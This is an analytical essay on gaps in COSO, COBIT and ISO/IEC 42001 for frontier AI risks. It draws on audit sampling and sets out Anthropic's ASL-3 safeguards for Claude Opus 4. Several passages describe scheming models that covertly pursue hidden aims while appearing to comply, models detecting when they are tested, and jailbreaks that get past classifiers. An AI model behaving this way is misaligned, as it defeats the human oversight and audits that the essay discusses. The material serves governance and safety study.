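# Frontier AI risks that COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 do not cover

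## How auditors write and test a control

Internal control is the system of rules, processes and procedures that an organisation uses to keep its operations efficient, its reports accurate and its conduct lawful. This definition follows *An Introduction to Internal Control* (2025), a video by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) about its internal control standards for federal agencies. Most organisations start from a catalogue of existing controls. Three widely used catalogues are COSO's framework, which accountants know from financial reporting; COBIT, for information technology; and ISO/IEC 42001, for the management of AI systems.

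A company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can borrow from all three. But the catalogues are general, and they contain little or nothing specific on five risks that come with such models:

- A model may cross a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability (at helping someone make a biological weapon, say) at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The developer may fail to notice the crossing, or notice and not act.
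- A foreign state may steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever copies them has the model, without the safeguards its developer built around it.
- Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Misuse by staff, or misbehaviour by the model, can then do harm before any outsider has examined it.
- Capabilities may jump. If a new model can do things that its developer did not forecast, the safeguards in place are the ones for a weaker system.
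- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. One route to it is scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.

Each of these risks raises two questions: whether anyone can write down what a control has to achieve, and whether anyone can show that the control achieves it. A yes to one does not settle the other, and auditors have long kept them separate. The 
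requirement that two people approve a payment is a simple, uncontroversial example of how they do this.

### Two signatures on a payment

One risk in paying suppliers is that someone in the accounts department could invent a supplier, enter a false invoice and send the company's money to a friend, or could type an extra zero by mistake. A control objective is the aim of a control, and AICPA (2019), the American accountants' professional body, defines it in relation to the risks that the control should reduce. Here a usable objective would be that every payment above $10,000 goes to a real supplier, in the correct amount, for something the company received. An auditor can check a particular payment against that objective. "Payments are appropriate" would be too vague, because two honest auditors could disagree about the same transfer.

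The control is the procedure that should meet the objective. For example, the payment system releases a transfer above $10,000 only after two authorised people, neither of whom entered the invoice, have checked it against the order and delivery note and approved it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, explains how to test a control in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting. The auditor first assesses design effectiveness, which is whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the proper authority operated it exactly as written. This usually takes a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one payment from the invoice to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff, and asks people along the way what they do and why.

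A walkthrough can expose flaws in a control that diligence can't fix. For example, a clerk might be able to split an $18,000 invoice in two to stay under the limit, the second approver might see an amount and a button but not the invoice, or the finance director might be able to switch the rule off. In any of these cases, the money could still go to the friend even with every approval on file.

To test operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control worked as described over a period and whether the people who ran it had the authority and competence to do so. The PCAOB ranks the methods, from weakest to strongest evidence, as asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is never enough. In the payments example, the auditor can inspect the approval records, or re-perform the control by comparing the invoice, the order and the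 delivery note again. The auditor needs more evidence for riskier controls, and tests that span a longer period provide more evidence.

Auditors call a missing approval a deviation, but it does not prove that money was paid improperly. *AS 2315*, PCAOB's sampling standard, gives the example of a payment that shows no sign of the required approval but may still be proper. PCAOB also accepts that a control can be effective without a perfect record, so auditors need a way to state how many deviations are acceptable.

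### Fifty-nine clean items

A large company may make tens of thousands of such payments a year, and no auditor reads them all. The auditor draws a random sample and reasons from it. If the control fails on a fraction p of payments, one randomly chosen payment is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent choices are all clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a control fails on 5 percent of payments. The probability of finding no failures in a sample of 58 payments is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 0.051. For 59 payments, it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. So 59 is the smallest sample for which a clean result would be less than 5 percent likely if the true failure rate were 5 percent or higher. Auditors usually describe such a result as giving 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. This confidence level describes how rarely the method misleads, not the probability that this company's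 rate is below 5 percent. To calculate that probability, the auditor would also need some prior view of how often such controls fail.

The general rule takes two lines. Set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors use the same formula. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death. If none of n patients died and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk of death is 3/n. For a control, the limit is 1 percent after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

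The tolerable rate is the highest rate of control failure an auditor will accept, and auditors do not set it very low. The PCAOB regards 5 percent or less as reasonable when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample alone, and 10 percent or more when other tests provide part of the assurance. In its worked example, a sample of 60 items with no failures is enough for a tolerable rate of 5 percent, but two or more failures may be too many.

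Practice is close to this. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the Big Four and two other international accounting firms, whose reported inputs imply samples of 22 to 59 items. The 59 is the case just derived, and the 22 comes from a tolerable rate of 10 percent and 90 percent confidence. The firms typically plan for no failures, and one failure in 59 raises the upper limit from 5 percent to roughly 8. After a failure, two of the firms allow the auditor to double the sample. Another said it usually does not, because it expects to find more failures in a bigger sample.

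A control that fails on one payment in a hundred would pass the 59-item test more than half the time. That is tolerable for payments, because one bad transfer costs a limited sum and the company has other chances to catch it, but it is much less tolerable where a single failure could be catastrophic.

The formula also assumes that the trials represent real use. The PCAOB says every item in the population should have a chance of being selected, ideally from the whole period under audit. If approvals lapse every August, a random draw across the year will include August in about the right proportion. But no draw can include a transfer made outside the payment system, because it left no record to select. Similarly, the PCAOB notes that an auditor who confirms the recorded customer debts will not discover unrecorded ones.

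The other assumption is that testing something does not change it. Old payment records come close to meeting this assumption. If the approver clicked in March and the auditor picks the payment in November, the approver cannot change what happened, and could alter the record only by forging it. Watching the approver at work is weaker evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. The paper presents this as a benefit of audits, and it is, but it also biases any test that the person being tested expects. The PCAOB therefore has auditors vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year, to keep them unpredictable. Both assumptions are harder to defend for an AI model, since its worst failures may be rare and it may detect that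 it is being tested.

### What an auditor's opinion is worth

The auditor then gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, which the auditor reaches by collecting enough appropriate evidence to make a wrong opinion unlikely. Reasonable assurance does not correspond to a single percentage. The accounting firms' 90 to 95 percent confidence applies to samples, and an opinion also draws on walkthroughs and considerable judgement.

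If a company restricts what the auditor may examine, the auditor has to decline to give an opinion or leave the job. The severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail and how large the resulting error could be, not on whether an error has already occurred. A finance director therefore cannot answer a finding about the payment rule by pointing out that nobody has stolen anything yet. If an auditor applied this test to an AI company, the company could not answer a finding by pointing to its clean incident record.

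The auditors in the PCAOB standards come from outside firms and write for investors. Large organisations usually also have internal auditors, who report to the board and not to the managers whose work they examine. They list everything in the company that they could audit, rank the list by risk, and have the board approve a plan, typically for the next twelve months. They then test the design and operation of controls much as described above, report what they find, and check later that any problems have been fixed.

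### Internal audit at a frontier developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) starts from a gap in the existing checks on developers. Outside evaluators tested particular capabilities of particular models, and certifiers attested to information security. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about a developer's governance as a whole, or about its compliance with its own frontier safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, with results going to the board, but can choose who does the work.

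The proposal divides the work into three levels.

| Level of audit | What the auditor examines | How fast the findings go stale | What the audit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous-capability tests, refusals, filters on outputs | Fast, as new jailbreaks and new model designs appear | Whether a thief could take the weights |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, protection of weights, incident response | At a middling pace, since infrastructure changes more slowly than models | How dangerous the model is |
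| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, routes for raising concerns | Slowly, since decision rights seldom change | Whether the technical controls work |

The ratings are Gomez and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, but the ordering is plausible. The difficulty is that the audits that examine the danger most directly go out of date soonest, and are also the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, while the proposal cites a major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three newer models between yearly model-level audits.

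Gomez and colleagues would keep the annual cycle for governance and stable parts of the infrastructure, run automated checks continuously where logs allow it, and audit models quarterly or half-yearly after a trigger such as an unexpected capability gain. A one-off rapid review is also possible. It takes six to eight weeks, about half the interval between releases, and provides only limited assurance, a lower grade based on less evidence.

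Governance audits last longest, but they can stop reflecting what the engineers are doing. The proposal cites the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper but had not patched vulnerabilities it knew about.

In one of the proposal's example tests, which would suit any payments auditor, the auditor verifies cryptographically that the model in public use is the same one that went through the safety evaluation. The auditor could do this by computing a hash of each version's weights and comparing the two. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. This is re-performance, the strongest evidence on PCAOB's scale, and it gives a yes-or-no answer for each release. A match shows that the company deployed the model it tested, but not how good the testing was.

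In another example test, the auditor confirms that the evaluators used rigorous elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out the most the model can do, and that the results accurately reflect the model's capabilities. This is by far the more important test, but it is much less well specified. The payments auditor can compare the invoice with an order and a delivery note. Here the auditor would need some independent knowledge of what the model can do, and the company relied on the evaluation itself to find that out.

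Homewood and colleagues' example of how a reviewer could turn a safety framework into controls has a related problem. Their mock objective is that the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, stays accurate after the model's release. They list five mock controls for this objective, each marked yes or no, including two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threat model and a meeting after each release. An auditor could test all five within days, but all five could be marked yes while the safety case was wrong, because the two monitors might miss the error and the meeting might not discuss it.

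Whether a control would work if followed as written is a question of design effectiveness, which a compliance review alone will not answer. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which examine whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. For payments, the gap between the two is small, because it is easy to see how having a second person check an invoice stops a false one. For a safety case, someone would first have to show that monitors and meetings catch the errors that matter.

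## What COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 say, and where they stop

COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 set out the kinds of control a company should have, and the company writes the specific controls itself, such as the rule about two approvals above $10,000. So it would prove little if none of the three mentioned biological weapons, for example. The important questions are how close their clauses come to the five frontier risks and whether an auditor who followed those clauses would have anything to check.

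### COSO and its eight capabilities

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint initiative of five American bodies of accountants, financial executives and internal auditors. The current version of its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, from 2013, has five components and 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies these components and principles to systems that produce content such as text, images and code, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

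| Component | Principles | Typical advice for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1 integrity and ethical values; 2 board oversight; 3 structure and responsibility; 4 competence; 5 accountability | An acceptable-use policy, a named owner for each tool, staff training |
| Risk assessment | 6 suitable objectives; 7 risks to those objectives; 8 fraud; 9 significant change | "What if" exercises, a risk register that staff update whenever a model changes |
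| Control activities | 10 choice of controls; 11 general controls over technology; 12 policies and procedures | Human review of doubtful outputs, approvals for changes to prompts and settings |
| Information and communication | 13 relevant, good-quality information; 14 internal communication; 15 external communication | Records of prompts, outputs and model versions; warnings on unverified outputs |
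| Monitoring | 16 ongoing or separate evaluations; 17 reporting of deficiencies | Accuracy dashboards, simulated attacks, a log of problems and fixes |

COSO then sorts uses of AI into eight "capability types" and gives sample risks, controls and metrics for each. The types are extracting data (from customers' emails, for example), cleaning and combining data, processing transactions such as insurance claims, running multi-step workflows, producing forecasts and analyses, watching for anomalies, summarising long documents, and helping staff through a chat window.

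COSO uses "capability" to mean a job that a company has given to a model. In a frontier safety framework, the word means what a model could do if someone tried hard to make it, whether or not anyone has given it that job. The two meanings hardly overlap, so COSO would put two models that match invoices to purchase orders in the same type even if only one of them could help a novice make a pathogen.

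COSO chose that meaning because it wrote for managers who use AI in their operations, compliance and risk teams, financial controllers, IT security staff, boards, and internal and external auditors. One of the five authors works at Meta, which trains its own large models, but as director of modern finance. COSO's sample entry for a company's inventory of AI uses is an invoice reader that belongs to the accounts payable team, has "moderate" criticality and runs on a third-party model, GPT-4o. The developer of that model appears in the guidance only as a vendor whose updates the company should check before relying on them.

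The list of risks also takes the user's side. COSO gives seven groups:

- Input data may be wrong, incomplete or of unknown origin.
- The model may invent facts, or become less accurate as conditions change.
- Nobody may be able to explain how it reached an output.
- Attackers may hide instructions in its inputs (prompt injection) and so extract confidential data or hijack a process.
- Its outputs may be biased.
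- A vendor may give the company little sight of how it trains and updates the model.
- Staff may change prompts and settings faster than the company's approval process can follow.

A frontier developer has these seven problems too, since it also pays suppliers and closes its books. But the document doesn't mention dangerous-capability thresholds, theft of model weights by a state, internal deployment of unreleased models, unpredicted jumps in ability or scheming models.

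Some of the principles come fairly close, though. Under Principle 9, a company should reassess its risks before a change in a model's architecture, training data or safety filters affects operations. If a developer applied this to itself, it would have to assess each new model before its own staff began to use it, which a rule about public releases would not require. Under Principle 11, a company should treat models like its other IT assets, with restricted access, separation of duties and documented approval of changes. That advice fits model weights well. But COSO leaves network security and other ordinary IT controls to existing guidance, and does not discuss how strong an attacker the controls should stop.

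Under Principle 8, on fraud, COSO warns that AI agents bring a risk of "excessive agency", a term security specialists use for a system that has more freedom or permissions than its task needs. COSO recommends asking how people inside or outside the company could exploit this. The term could also apply to loss of control, but COSO treats the agent as a weak point that a fraudster might use and does not mention the possibility that the agent itself might work against the company.

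COSO's closest equivalent to a dangerous-capability threshold is an example about a sales forecast. The company compares the model's forecasts with actual sales, and retrains the model or returns to an older version if the error exceeds a set tolerance for two periods in a row. Like a capability threshold, this rule has a measurement, a limit, and a required action when the measurement passes the limit. But nearly all of COSO's sample metrics, such as extraction accuracy, forecast error and the rate of invented facts, signal a problem only when a model performs worse. A model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold by becoming more capable, so these metrics would probably improve when it did.

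The controls are also aimed mainly at mistakes. COSO advises companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need evidence, because models can be confidently wrong, and to send low-confidence outputs to a human reviewer. These are sensible protections against mistakes, but they offer much less protection against scheming, because a scheming model's outputs would look right to the reviewer and the model would have no reason to report low confidence in them.

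### COBIT and the board's appetite for risk

COBIT comes from ISACA, a professional association whose members work in IT audit, security, governance and risk. ISACA's *COBIT 2019 Framework* covers all the technology and information processing that an enterprise puts in place to achieve its goals, inside or outside the IT department. That would include an unreleased model that a developer's engineers use to write code.

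COBIT 2019 has 40 objectives in five domains, one for the board (Evaluate, Direct and Monitor) and four for management. ISACA's *Employing COBIT 2019 for Enterprise Governance Strategy* summarises the management domains: Align, Plan and Organise (APO) covers strategy and organisation; Build, Acquire and Implement (BAI) covers getting new systems and fitting them into the business; Deliver, Service and Support (DSS) covers running those systems, including their security; and Monitor, Evaluate and Assess (MEA) covers checking performance against internal targets, internal control objectives and outside requirements.

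Three of COBIT's 40 objectives are most relevant to frontier risks. Under "managed risk" (APO12), the company collects data on its technology risks, analyses them, keeps an inventory, reports on them, chooses a portfolio of measures and responds when something goes wrong. Under "managed security services" (DSS05), it defends its networks and devices against malware and intrusion, controls physical and electronic access, and monitors for security events. Under "managed system of internal control" (MEA02), managers check whether their own controls work and report the ones that don't.

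A developer could list all five frontier risks under COBIT's APO12 but would struggle to supply the details it requires. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) Control Objectives for Information and Related Technologies* (2026) reproduces the wording of COBIT's practices and matches them to another catalogue's controls. Under that wording, the risk inventory should hold "known risk", with its expected frequency and potential impact. A company can estimate the frequency of failed payments from its own records, but no one has records from which to estimate how often a state steals a frontier model or how often a model escapes its developer's control. An inventory of known risks also cannot include a capability that nobody forecast.

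Under COBIT, as the Secure Controls Framework reproduces it, directors should make sure that the company manages "risk to enterprise value" from its use of technology. They should also have reasonable assurance that this risk does not exceed their risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to accept. DSS05 similarly aims to keep information security risk at a level the enterprise finds acceptable. A board could therefore decide that it cannot afford to stop a foreign intelligence service, record that decision, accept the risk, and still follow COBIT.

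ISACA's 2025 white paper, *Leveraging COBIT for Effective AI System Governance*, applies COBIT's domains to an AI system's life cycle, from design to monitoring. In the deployment phase, for instance, the BAI domain calls for testing and validation before a system goes into use. The paper lists five categories of AI risk: ethical usage, policy and governance, technology and infrastructure, operational and organisational, and "emerging and strategic". Frontier risks would presumably fall under the last. The worked example is an online shop that introduces an AI customer service agent and has to deal with bias, comply with regulation and maintain the agent's performance.

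ISACA's *Six Reasons to Leverage COBIT for AI Systems Governance* lists aligning AI with business goals, such as efficiency and return on investment, as the first benefit. Other benefits include avoiding waste, establishing clear ownership of each project, and assessing risk to minimise "potential disruptions". In *AI ガバナンスに関する情報提供* (2025), a collection of reviews of ISACA's AI publications by its Tokyo chapter, ISACA members 小宮 and 高橋 praised the white paper's risk scenarios and worked example. But they also found that COBIT, which has to suit every kind of information technology, is abstract in places as a guide to AI and needs more concrete goals and methods for each phase.

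ISACA has since updated its AI guidance and COBIT. The 2026 edition of another white paper, *The Promise and Peril of the AI Revolution*, covers AI agents and the consequences of quantum-resistant cryptography, and tells business leaders to assume that their organisations already use AI. In November 2026, COBIT 7 replaced COBIT 2019. *COBIT 7 adds AI risk scenarios to ISACA's governance framework* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new version includes AI scenarios in its "risk profile", one of the design factors that a company uses to tailor COBIT to its circumstances. The accompanying toolkit uses the company's answers to suggest how far to develop each objective. A worrying AI scenario can therefore raise the priority of "managed risk", but it does not add a test that a model has to pass.

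### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Of the three catalogues, it is the only one a company can be certified against, and it comes closest to covering the frontier risks.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems, including frontier developers. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's other management standards. The company must work out its context and who has a stake in its AI systems (clause 4), commit its leadership to an AI policy (5), plan for risks and set objectives (6), provide people and resources (7), carry out the plans (8), evaluate the results through internal audits and management reviews (9), and correct what went wrong (10). These clauses require a process but do not set a level of safety that a model must meet.

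Clause 6 contains most of what matters for frontier risks. The company first sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses its AI risks, including their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and chooses how to treat them. It compares its chosen controls with the 38 listed in Annex A to check that it has not overlooked anything. These 38 fall into nine groups: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers.

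The 38 controls are not compulsory. In a Statement of Applicability, the company lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can also add its own controls. A developer could therefore add "the company tests every model for biological-weapons capability before staff outside the research team can use it" and have the certification auditors check it like any other control. It could also leave this out, as long as its risk assessment supports the omission.

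ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, which COSO and COBIT don't have in this form. The company has to assess how the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of a system could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. A developer whose own tests show that a model can help with biological weapons could hardly do this honestly without mentioning those weapons.

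Several companies that build frontier models hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Amazon's cloud division announced one in November 2024 covering four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other companies; Q Business, an office assistant; a tool for reading documents; and a tool for transcribing speech. Microsoft's certificate from 2025 covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version.

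The value of such a certificate depends on its scope, which the company proposes. A certificate for a cloud service or an office assistant covers how the company manages that product, and may not cover how it stores the weights of its next, unreleased model. Even within the scope, the certifier attests that the management system conforms to the standard, not that a particular model is safe. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year, while Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. Because a company need not publish its Statement of Applicability, a customer who sees the certificate may not know whether any of the controls behind it concerns a catastrophic risk.

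### The five risks against the three catalogues

In the table below, "named" means the text refers to the risk itself. "Reachable" means a clause on a related matter would cover the risk if the company chose to apply it that way. "Absent" means only the general duty to assess risks applies. The COBIT column refers to COBIT 2019.

| Risk | COSO, 2026 guidance | COBIT 2019 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
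| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Reachable, through risk indicators that trigger an action | Absent; the board's risk appetite is the only limit | Reachable, through the assessment of foreseeable misuse |
| Theft of weights by a state | Reachable, through access controls on models | Reachable, through managed security services | Reachable; the guidance on operating AI systems lists model theft as a threat, whoever the thief is |
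| Internal deployment | Reachable, through the inventory of AI uses and reassessment before a change | Reachable, through testing before a system goes into use | Reachable, through the controls on deployment and use |
| Sudden capability gains | Reachable, through reassessment after significant change | Reachable, through the management of IT changes | Reachable, through reassessment after significant change |
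| Loss of control and scheming | Loss of control reachable, through "excessive agency"; scheming absent | Absent | Loss of control reachable, through human oversight; scheming absent |

These ratings involve judgement, and a generous reader could raise some of the "absent" cells, but none could fairly be raised to "named". ISO/IEC 42001 comes nearest because it mentions model theft, but it does not distinguish protection against a competitor's curious employee from protection against an intelligence service, which is a very different task.

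Some "reachable" clauses would also work much better than others. Internal deployment is the easiest of the five to cover, because an unreleased model that staff use is still an AI system in use, and all three catalogues already expect a company to know which systems it runs and to test them before use. The clauses on change are weaker than they look. They respond to events the company can see, such as a new training run or a vendor's update. A capability jump is an unplanned effect of a planned and approved change, so the company would reassess at the right time but might look for the wrong thing.

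### Whose losses count

The gaps have a common cause, which is that in all three catalogues the organisation sets its own objectives or limits and judges a risk by its effect on them. Under COSO's Principle 6, the company specifies its objectives, and under Principle 7 it asks what could prevent it from achieving them. The objectives are of three kinds, which COSO's chair, Lucia Wind, named when she described the purpose of the 2026 guidance as support for "reliable operations, reporting, and compliance" (*COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*, Journal of Accountancy).

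Harm to outsiders can fall under any of these, but only once it has become a problem for the company. For example, bias mainly harms the people a system treats unfairly, but COSO's entry on bias describes it as a source of "legal, regulatory, or reputational exposure" and of poor decisions that may cost the company revenue. Principle 15, on external communication, covers cases where AI materially affects customers, partners, regulators or investors, but does not list the general public. COSO does refer readers to a separate maturity model that includes social and environmental impacts.

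This works reasonably well for ordinary harms, because the law makes the company pay for them. ISACA's *COBIT A Practical Guide for AI Governance* describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline refused to honour the chatbot's promise and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline compensate the customer. Rulings like this make chatbot errors a business risk, so even a company that cares only about its own money has a reason to control them.

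Risk to enterprise value understates risk to the public when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion a year, but the owners cannot lose more than the whole company, so their own expected loss is at most $500 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $2 billion a year would save the world five times what it cost, but the owners would spend at least four times what they saved. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay. A board could follow COBIT's wording exactly, keep the risk to enterprise value within its risk appetite, and still reject the safeguard.

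Many boards would not reason this coldly, because directors of AI companies have consciences and reputations, and some of these companies have written public safety into their founding documents. COSO and COBIT both allow, but do not require, a company to adopt "our models do not contribute to mass casualties" as an objective. If it does, everything in both frameworks applies to that objective. A law could make the objective mandatory, since compliance with the law is one of COSO's three kinds of objective.

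ISO/IEC 42001 is a partial exception because its impact assessment requires a company to consider effects on society. The company still decides which risks are acceptable and which controls are necessary. It would have to include the $10 trillion in its documents, but the standard does not specify how much weight to give it.

### The defence from generality

People who work with these catalogues could fairly object that much of this criticism misses their purpose. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes the COSO guidance as applicable to all entities, and a text that has to suit a dairy, a hospital and a bank can't have a chapter on pathogens. COSO also doesn't require two signatures on payments above $10,000, and nobody considers that a gap. COSO credits its framework's long life to flexibility and says the components do not prescribe any particular technology. Each catalogue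 can also take in new subjects. COSO can do so through its risk principles, ISO/IEC 42001 through the controls a company can add, and COBIT through what ISACA calls focus areas, which are sets of objectives for a single topic such as cybersecurity or cloud computing. COBIT could have a focus area for frontier AI. Detailed rules would also go out of date as the field changes, while a general duty to reassess after each significant change would stay valid.

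This defence is right that a company can write the controls. Suppose a developer uses COSO to write one for biological-weapons capability. Under Principle 6, it adopts the objective that any model that gives a novice substantial help with such a weapon must have stronger safeguards before it goes into use. Under Principle 7, it records the risk and picks a set of test questions as the indicator and a score of 60 percent as the limit. Under Principle 10, it bars deployment of any model that scores higher until the safeguards are in place, and under Principle 16, it has a separate team review the results. Every step follows the framework, and the result looks much like the payment control.

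An auditor can easily assess operating effectiveness by checking that the company ran the test on every model, recorded the scores and held back any model that scored above 60 percent. Design effectiveness is harder to assess, because the auditor has to judge whether a model that scores 59 percent is safe to deploy without the stronger safeguards. The questions may be too easy, the danger may start at 40 percent, or the testers may have given up too soon. None of these points is covered by COSO, COBIT or ISO/IEC 42001. A second developer could set the limit at 85 percent, use half as many questions and conform just as well.

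The company also chooses its own $10,000 limit for payments, but an auditor who doubts that limit can test it. The company's records show how much money passes below the limit, so the auditor can calculate how much a thief could take. Accounting rules define a correct entry, and auditors have long experience judging how large an error must be to matter. The general framework works for payments because auditors can draw on all this specific knowledge. For frontier risks, the company would have to supply that knowledge itself, and the auditor would have little independent basis for disagreeing.

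ISACA's audit materials have this problem even with ordinary AI systems. Its AI audit toolkit has a long list of questions, with assessment methods and the evidence to collect for each. 小林, 今本 and colleagues, who reviewed the toolkit for the Tokyo chapter, found the methods and evidence specific enough for practical use, but noted that it has no clear criteria for passing or failing, so each organisation has to define its own. This is inconvenient but manageable for a shop's customer service agent, because the shop can decide how many wrong answers to accept and count them. With a dangerous-capability test, the organisation that sets the pass mark also wants to release the model.

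Because generative AI gives probable rather than certain results, COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change, and that companies may come to judge a system by several tolerance ranges at once. Its examples are ranges for accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and the speed at which models change. A developer could add dangerous capability to that list, but would again have to invent the range.

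An audit against a company's own criteria is still useful because it would catch a developer that set a limit of 60 percent and ignored it, or that skipped the test when a release was late. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is a compliance review. An auditor can do slightly more under ISO/IEC 42001, because the company has to justify its exclusions in writing and the auditor can challenge a justification that contradicts the company's own impact assessment. An adequacy review needs other criteria, which could come from the developers' frontier safety frameworks, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix or, for security, NIST SP 800-53, the US government's much more detailed catalogue of controls.

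## Dangerous-capability thresholds: the safeguards activated for Claude Opus 4

A developer that needs more specific criteria than COSO, COBIT or ISO/IEC 42001 provide can turn to its frontier safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

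In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It activated them because of a capability threshold in its policy, although it had not found that the model had crossed that threshold.

### A decision under doubt

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Every earlier Claude model had run under level 2 (ASL-2), which included training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 (ASL-3), required once a model reached certain capability thresholds, added stronger protection against misuse and theft.

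The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the point at which a model could "significantly assist" people who have a basic background in science or technology, and who work alone or in groups, to make, acquire or use such weapons. An undergraduate degree in a science subject counts as a basic background.

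Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean asking novices to build a weapon. Anthropic instead used proxy tasks that stand in for parts of the work, including some on how to acquire a virus. In red-teaming sessions, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic also assessed how well the model used tools and carried out long tasks, and outside partners did their own red-teaming.

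Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had improved on some of the biological tasks but was still far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks, and some outside partners reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, improved only modestly, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

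None of this established whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. Anthropic wrote that such evaluations take longer as a model approaches a threshold, and that it was still determining whether ASL-3 was necessary. It activated ASL-3 anyway on 22 May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. It had planned to do so since the release of Sonnet 3.7, because it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to need practice running them.

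The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were arguably mandatory, although *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement, presents them as a precaution that the company's policy allowed. As the announcement describes the policy, a model needed ASL-3 if it had reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. Opus 4 seems to meet the second condition, because Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3. An auditor would care about the difference because a company breaks its rules if it skips a mandatory control, but not if it drops a voluntary one.

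Either way, the rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the case for fewer safeguards. An inconclusive test of a model should lead to more safeguards, just as a payment system should hold a transfer until both approvals arrive.

### What ASL-3 added

Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that weapons projects take a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and last a long time. A model would therefore help most through many exchanges over a long period. For this reason, the safeguards focus on blocking universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections, rather than on hiding single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. In a companion report on the safeguards, Anthropic described the worst universal jailbreaks as those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

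The main barrier is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content in real time. Anthropic sorted uses of Claude into three categories (prohibited, permissible but relevant to weapons, and clearly permissible) and generated artificial examples of each to train the classifiers. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

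Slower but more accurate monitors review the traffic afterwards. A "bug bounty" rewards outside researchers for reporting jailbreaks, and specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks offered there. Anthropic can generate many variations of a newly found jailbreak and retrain the classifiers, which it expects to take days to weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

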